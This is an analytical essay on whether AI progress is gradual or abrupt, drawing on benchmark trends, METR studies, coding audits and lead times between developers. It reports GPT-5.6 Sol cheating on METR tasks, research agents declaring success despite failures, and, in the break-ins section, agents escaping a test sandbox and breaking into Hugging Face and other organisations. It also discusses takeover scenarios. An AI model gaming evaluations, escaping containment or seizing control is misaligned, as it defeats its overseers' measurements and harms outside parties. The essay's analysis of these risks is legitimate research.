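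When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The first analysis couldn't show any gap because it required the two lines to meet. If we extend the later pair of lines backwards, they cross in about February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. The April date may therefore be partly a side effect of the method, and it isn't evidence that anything specific happened that month.

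The arrival of reasoning models is probably the best candidate for a discontinuity in the index, but the jump was equal to less than a year of progress. By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate discontinuity must equal at least ten years of progress. The lasting change was in the rate of progress, which more than doubled. The same chart therefore supports both a gradualist who cites the small jump and a critic who cites the sharp change in slope.

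None of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 was more than about two months of progress above or below the line. Some closeness is inevitable because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, but a single large leap would still have stood out.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon partly avoids the problem with arbitrary points. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The mathematics is nearly the same as the ECI's, except that METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. People who have never heard of the index can therefore understand a doubling from one hour to two.

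Witkin objects that the times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If everyone in the group worked twice as fast as a typical programmer, METR would report horizons half as long as it should. But it would still get the doubling time right, because every model's horizon would be halved. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between long and short tasks.

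METR's estimate of the doubling time depends a good deal on the start date. In January 2026 it was about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. When Epoch AI applied its two-line method to METR's figures, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, smaller and later than the one it found in the ECI. This supports the ECI result because METR's scale doesn't depend on Epoch AI's formula. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, since they cover the same models and both rely on tasks with clear answers.

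The most recent horizon estimates are the least reliable. METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months before, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. The estimate was only two months ahead of that trend, so Lee is right that nobody could tell whether the jump was real.

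### Three horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. METR (2026) reported that it had caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR normally counts a success as a failure if the model broke the rules or used a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* and R&D World give the results under three scoring rules. The last column of the table converts these results into months of progress beyond Claude Opus 4.6, assuming one doubling every four months. The two models were released about five months apart.

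| How METR counts attempts that cheat | Sol's 50% time horizon | Progress since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | none |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | about 10 months |
| As successes | over 270 hours | over 18 months |

Progress over those five months was zero, twice the usual rate, or nearly four times the usual rate, depending on the rule. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

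Each rule has a clear fault. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates Sol's ability if it couldn't. Excluding those attempts removes data on several of the longest tasks, which METR needed most. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post, although the post is not flattering.

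In November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

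If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew a little over threefold between Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra, which came out seven months later. That is one doubling every four months, so the long-run trend continued through the period when progress might have stalled or jumped with Sol. It also makes a 270-hour horizon for Sol hard to believe, since Astra is newer and stronger. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are different. But METR's error would have to be large to change this conclusion, because an error of a factor of two shifts a model by only about four months on the trend.

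### From half a percent to 63%

Progress in 2026 looked abrupt on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

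These scores all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and context during a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. With the adapter, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day, and the test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

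TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game once the harness retained the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

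Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still an enormous gain for two models released two months apart. A developer's own adapter may be the better guide to what its customers can do with a model, if they will have the same software. But it can't show how much the model itself improved unless the older model is tested with it too.

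### Was Astra a jump?

On the other measures, the improvement from Sol to Astra looks modest. Astra scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several benchmarks, six points more than Sol. OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with about half as much time per task. Epoch AI scored Sol at 161 on the ECI and Astra at 167.

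We can use the ECI formula to check whether a six-point rise is compatible with the leap on ARC-AGI-3. The curve that passes through the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra has a slope of 0.48 and a difficulty of about 166. We can then use this curve to predict the scores of the two models in between.

| Model | ECI | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% | 0.5% (fitted) |
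| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 62.7% | 62.7% (fitted) |

Sol falls almost exactly on the curve. On this reading, Astra's gain over Sol doesn't require a jump in general capability, because scores on a steep benchmark rise quickly as a model passes the middle of its range. Claude Opus 5's result is more surprising. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that it scored almost four times as much as Sol, yet the two models are only half a point apart on the ECI. Claude Opus 5 seems to have had an advantage at learning unfamiliar games that its results on other benchmarks don't reflect. A curve through two points can't prove any of this, and with four models we could draw other curves, but the example shows that the largest leap on a chart isn't necessarily the one that most needs explaining.

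A more direct test is to compare Astra with Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 in April 2026, and Astra set a new one of 167 in September, a little under four and a half months later. At the trend's rate, that gain would take about four and a half months, so Astra was roughly on schedule. Claude Fable 5 briefly held the record in between, with 162.5 in June. Measured from that score, Astra was about a month ahead of schedule.

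Epoch AI's trend line, which it fitted without Astra, gives a score of 165.3 for the day Astra came out, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score is well inside that interval. A score of 171 or more would have been outside it, and about five months ahead of the trend. The ECI can therefore show a jump of less than a year's progress, but Astra's score doesn't show one.

We can test later models against the same line. For 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it gives about 168, with an interval from 165 to 174. One record in twenty should exceed the upper limit even if nothing has changed, so a single score above 174 wouldn't prove a break from the trend, but two in a row would be strong evidence of one.

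Whether progress looks smooth or abrupt also depends on which models we include. METR's study of Anthropic used the company's own version of the ECI and found faster progress than Anthropic had published. According to Globaia, this was mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. If a company develops three models and releases only the last, the public sees one large step instead of three smaller ones.

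### Where a real jump would show up

The ECI could detect a large jump in general capability but couldn't measure its size. On the curve above, a model with an ECI of 180, only about a year of progress beyond Astra, would score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A model with an ECI of 300 would also get nearly everything right, and we couldn't tell the two apart without harder tests. A ten-year discontinuity would add 140 points, so Epoch AI could report only that the model was above the top of the index's range. The longer tasks METR added in November matter because its old set had the same limitation.

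The ECI combines so many benchmarks that a jump in a single ability could go unnoticed. If a model became far better at breaking into computers and improved normally at everything else, its scores on one or two benchmarks would jump but the index would barely move. Claude Opus 5's result is a mild example. Such gains are compatible with Christiano's argument when they occur in abilities nobody is trying to improve, so researchers have to look at each ability separately.

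The scoring problem recurs with separate tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models might be getting steadily better at this without any change in the score, so when one finally produces a few useful designs, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. METR's staff could guard against this by grading each design on a scale, such as the hours of work it would need before they could use it.

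ARC-AGI-3 had a related weakness. In March it was too hard to show any differences between models, and by September, with the adapter, it was too easy. It was also too new to have an earlier trend, so AI Impacts would not call any jump on it robust, however large.

If general ability jumps, as Yudkowsky expects, the new model should beat its forecast scores on many benchmarks at once, including ones that give partial credit and ones its developer hasn't seen. This should hold even when older models are tested with the same harness. None of the leaps of 2026 has fit this pattern. Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 came closest, but its gains on the broader indices were ordinary.

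## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A benchmark index can show that AI systems are improving steadily without showing what the improvement is good for. The two abilities that matter most for takeoff are raising economic output, which Christiano's test measures, and doing AI research without human help, which could lead to self-sustaining acceleration. If scores rise much faster than these abilities, there are three possible explanations. The tests may be faulty. AI systems may have learned little beyond the kind of task tested, as Reed argues. Or the systems may be good at the real work, but something outside them, such as the time people need to check the results, limits the gains.

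Each explanation has different consequences for takeoff. If the tests are faulty, we know less about past progress than the charts suggest, but future progress needn't be any different. If abilities are narrow, AI will become useful in a new field only when developers find a way to train for it, and this could happen quickly. If something outside the systems limits their usefulness, improving them has little effect until somebody removes that limit. Years of improvement may then take effect together, as Christiano would expect if people were late to use AI in AI research.

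### Two audits of coding tests

For about two years, developers measured programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model gets the project's code and a description of the bug, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were responsible. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required something that the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests failed any solution that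 didn't contain a function called "get_annotation", although a programmer could have fixed the problem without it.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve these honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that score, so their slow progress is little evidence that they had stopped improving.

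Other faults made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description left out, and the model's written reasoning included information about this setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, so their training data had evidently included those problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

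The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit found that about 30% of these tasks were broken. An automated review checked by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

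Some of the broken tasks are too hard because their tests enforce unstated requirements, and others are too easy because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have got at least 14 points from broken ones. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks, so at least five points must come from tasks broken in some other way, where the model may have guessed a missing requirement or seen the solution in training.

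The faults can't explain the whole rise, however. Even if models had passed none of the broken tasks at first and all of them eight months later, this would account for only 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 must come from sound tasks. Models had clearly improved at programming, although by the end SWE-bench Pro exaggerated how good they were, or at least made it impossible to know.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

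Even a sound test checks only part of what a software project needs. Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to merge into the shared code. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. Roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

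On these figures, a model that scores 60% would produce a change that maintainers accept for about 30% of the problems. METR doesn't consider this a basic limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. A firm can get nearly the full benefit of the higher score if most of the rejected changes need only five minutes of correction, but not if most need rewriting.

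The gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers also affects estimates of how capable agents are more than estimates of how fast they are improving. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass, the number of acceptable changes doubles whenever the score doubles. The trend would be misleading only if the accepted share changed, for example because developers trained newer models harder on passing tests. METR's result combines several generations of agents, so it can't show whether that share has changed.

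### How much faster programmers work

The best-known evidence against benchmarks comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them time. At about the same time, METR found that AI systems could complete test tasks that take people an hour or two. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the trial as proof that AI tools were useless in general.

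The trial tested AI tools that are now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new developers, the saving was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

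Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps back the 20-hour task, the trial will find no saving.

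METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably helps programmers more than it did in early 2025 and that its new estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April to estimate how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. According to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in half an hour that would have taken an eight-hour day by hand.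 That is 16 times as fast, but if the researcher would never have spent a day on the chart, AI has added only the chart's value.

Value is the better guide to economic growth and is closer to what the models of self-sustaining acceleration require. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the first trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

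### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid both problems, since nobody has to give up AI or guess at its effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have accepted. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

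The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They also compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, to exclude changes that affected the whole company. They estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

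Engineers don't seem to have gamed this target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law suggests they might. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. He and his colleagues stress that these figures don't measure the value of the added code. They consider their estimate an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In projects that began before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

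Code review was the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table shows how it coped.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Engineers withdrew changes no more often than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But the records don't show defects that nobody has noticed yet, or whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company removed the bottleneck partly by checking less, which may prove harmless or may cause problems later.

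A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap between writing code and producing software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but new software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. This may be because writing code is a small part of the job. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a 30% rise in output would mean that writing code had been about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, checking it and persuading people to use it.

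Another possible explanation is that much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. Both explanations fit the totals but lead to different forecasts. If the first is right, output will rise a lot further once AI can do the other 64% of the work. If the second is right, even an AI that did everything might mostly produce software that few people want. The weak growth in downloads is some evidence for the second explanation, though people have limited time for new software, even when it is good.

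These studies support Yudkowsky's view that output can lag far behind technology. They weaken Christiano's argument from competition less, because companies are willing to pay for partial help. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

### Research without human help

If AI systems could do AI research alone, a shortage of human reviewers would matter less. Most tests of this ability give an agent a number to improve, such as how fast a small model trains. Researchers also have to decide which ideas to pursue, what would count as evidence, and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills with questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas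 that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for computer chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

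The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues who know the field well, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the method it had been looking for didn't exist. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

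The agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

The agents' ability looks narrow, since they had money, time and feedback but didn't use them well. Reed notes that Claude can write convincing advice about the card game *Dominion* but isn't very good at playing it. The agents, too, could produce plausible ideas and criticism but didn't know what to do when an idea failed.

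The gap could close quickly, though. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers can use the reviewers' verdicts to train models, as they use automatic checks of mathematics and code. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges that some of its leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the result depended on one model, the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Sol found more realistic data but still made no new contribution, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't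 test Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. It also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a team of AI agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted by an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Conference decisions are also partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

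Trehan and Chopra found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, while Kirgis and colleagues found that theirs abandoned good ideas too early. Both groups blame poor judgement about experiments, which suggests that telling an agent to be more confident or more cautious won't fix the problem.

In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat, even though the ECI had stayed on its trend. This is one person's interpretation of a company's chart, and a pass-or-fail score can stay flat while models get better at parts of a task. But if he is right, general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well models do real research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

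Even so, AI is speeding up AI research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and mainly to AI that assists researchers, as we would expect from agents that are good at engineering and bad at judgement. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows to what extent AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores. If it depends heavily on open-ended research, human judgement will become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that each additional AI agent would then add less than the one before, unless the number of human researchers also grew.

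### Solved and unsolved mathematics

In mathematics, AI performance on exam questions can be compared with performance on real research. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, where the problem writers already knew the answers. FrontierMath also has a set of 68 previously unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or 3%.

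The open problems are probably much harder than the exam problems, as well as more realistic, since human mathematicians had failed to solve any of them. The drop from 97.6% to 3% could therefore be due to the added difficulty, and doesn't necessarily show that success on exam problems fails to carry over to research.

The formula behind the ECI can be used to estimate roughly how much harder the open problems might be. If one model had achieved both scores, and both sets had the same steep slope as the curve for ARC-AGI-3 in the previous section, the open problems would be about 15 points harder, which is about a year of progress at the present rate. If both slopes were 0.1, they would be 72 points harder, or about five years of progress. We therefore can't use this comparison to predict how soon AI will solve most of these problems, and the formula may not apply to problems that need an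 entirely new idea.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the definitions in the file match the problem they care about, because the computer only confirms that the conclusion follows from those definitions. They also have to decide whether the result is interesting. A success rate can't be calculated from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried. The model may also have had a far larger budget for each problem than the fixed-budget run allowed.

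If most of the results hold up, they will be strong evidence that mathematical ability carries over from known problems to unknown ones. They would be much weaker evidence about other fields, because few have anything like Lean. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts this kind of uneven progress if only narrow capabilities accelerate. Mathematics may also soon face the same bottleneck as the software company, because an AI can produce manuscripts faster than specialists can read them.

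### Simulated and real break-ins

Computer security is the clearest case of test results carrying over. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how well AI systems can attack simulated computer networks. By May 2026, the systems' results were improving faster than the earlier trend. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

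Nobody had asked the agents to attack these organisations. What the agents had learned worked on systems that nobody had designed as a test. These incidents are hard to explain if good results on simulated attacks come only from faulty tests or memorised answers.

The known break-ins don't show how reliably agents can get into real networks, because we don't know about all the attempts that failed and the targets may have been easier than most. A simulation may also lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a well-defended company. A score of 50% on simulated networks therefore doesn't mean that an agent could get into half of all real ones.

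However, reliability matters less for an attacker than for an employee. An agent that completes 2% of insurance claims correctly is worthless, because somebody has to check every claim. But an agent with a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has an 87% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts. The agent can also tell when it has succeeded, so it doesn't need the human reviewers whose shortage slowed the software company.

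Hacking therefore avoids most of the obstacles that keep high benchmark scores from producing results in other work. Developers can build realistic practice targets, and an attacker doesn't need customers, permits or colleagues' agreement. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky have something similar in mind when they argue that world output is the wrong thing to watch. A benchmark gain could bring a dangerous ability into use within months, even if it adds almost nothing to output for years.

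## How far ahead the leading developer gets and what it keeps unreleased

A sudden gain in hacking ability matters more if only one developer has it. Christiano's argument depends on nobody keeping such an advantage for long. Competition can produce the intermediate steps only if rivals are close enough behind the leader to sell something nearly as good.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI has tracked which model held the highest score on its capabilities index over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

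Some of the changes of leader only replaced one OpenAI model with another. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch AI also counts even the smallest increase in the top score as a change of leader.

How quickly rivals catch up matters more for the competition argument. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, five points more than Anthropic's best public model. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0. The scores are so close that the models' order depends on when Epoch AI calculated them. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Fable 5 one point ahead.

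By October, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a gap of less than three months of progress at the usual rate. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this was above the earlier trend but caution that it is only one data point. The five-point lead is worth about four months of progress at the usual rate, but it may not have lasted, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

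Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the overall leader by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Their scores were also eight points lower, a gap that would normally take nearly seven months to close. The four-month figure is smaller because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the older leader, the gap is six months. Even six months may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

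The followers are close partly because they learn from the leader. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy the same practice tasks more cheaply. If the leader stopped releasing models, some of its rivals would fall further behind.

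### When a short lead is a large one

A lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when AI is improving faster. The table illustrates this using a measure of ability that doubles at regular intervals, such as the time horizon.

| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a seven-week lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
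| 2 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 3.1 times | 8 times |

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 1.7 times as long as its rival's. If they doubled every month, the same lead would make it 8 times as long. The rival's AI might then be able to finish a week's work, and the leader's two months' work.

This weakens Christiano's premise that a slightly worse system is nearly as valuable. Customers might buy last quarter's model at a discount if it can do 60% as much as the newest one, but perhaps not if it can do only an eighth as much. Rivals could then trail the leader by no more time than they do now and still have little to sell.

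The leader's advantage in capability can grow even if the rival falls no further behind in time. Suppose two developers follow Ord's growth equation with r = 2, and the rival is three months behind. A year before the leader's curve reaches infinity, the leader's AI is 1.25 times as capable as the rival's. It is twice as capable three months before that point and four times as capable one month before.

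An eightfold advantage in time horizon wouldn't necessarily give the leading developer eight times as much power. Its AI might still need factories, allies or permission, and a rival's weaker AI might be good enough to defend against it.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one actor a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough of a lead to take over the world if it chose to. He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough during the Industrial Revolution. If progress in a gradual takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of this length are fairly common today, and he thought a company might well keep one for the few years that takeoff lasts.

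Kokotajlo argued that spying and leaks kept anyone from taking over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies then had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from, whereas an AI company would have to keep its ideas secret for only a few years or months.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says its author had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 50 ideas a year, so the company is two years ahead. If AI then lets everyone find ideas ten times as fast, the rivals need only about ten weeks to find 100 ideas. To stay two years ahead, the company would need 1,000 secret ideas.

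How far ahead the leading developer gets depends on where its progress comes from. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach full speed.

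If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, that research speeds up both developers, like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

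Kokotajlo still thinks that short leads are common and could be decisive. He also thinks that a company which did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company using advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, usually after AI systems had taken over the company.

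A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over the world depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that a model based on ideas would probably be better. This matters because a lead in ability can grow while the lead in time stays fixed. But the lead in ideas grows quickly only if the leader makes most of its progress with its own secret ideas rather than public research.

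Automated research could make more of a company's progress private, because an unreleased model can help produce more ideas that the company keeps secret. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but other developers have similar systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, so a leading company would still need more staff and chips to keep widening its lead. Nobody has published how much of the field's progress comes from each company, so we can't tell whether any of them is near Kokotajlo's 30%.

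### Models the public can't use

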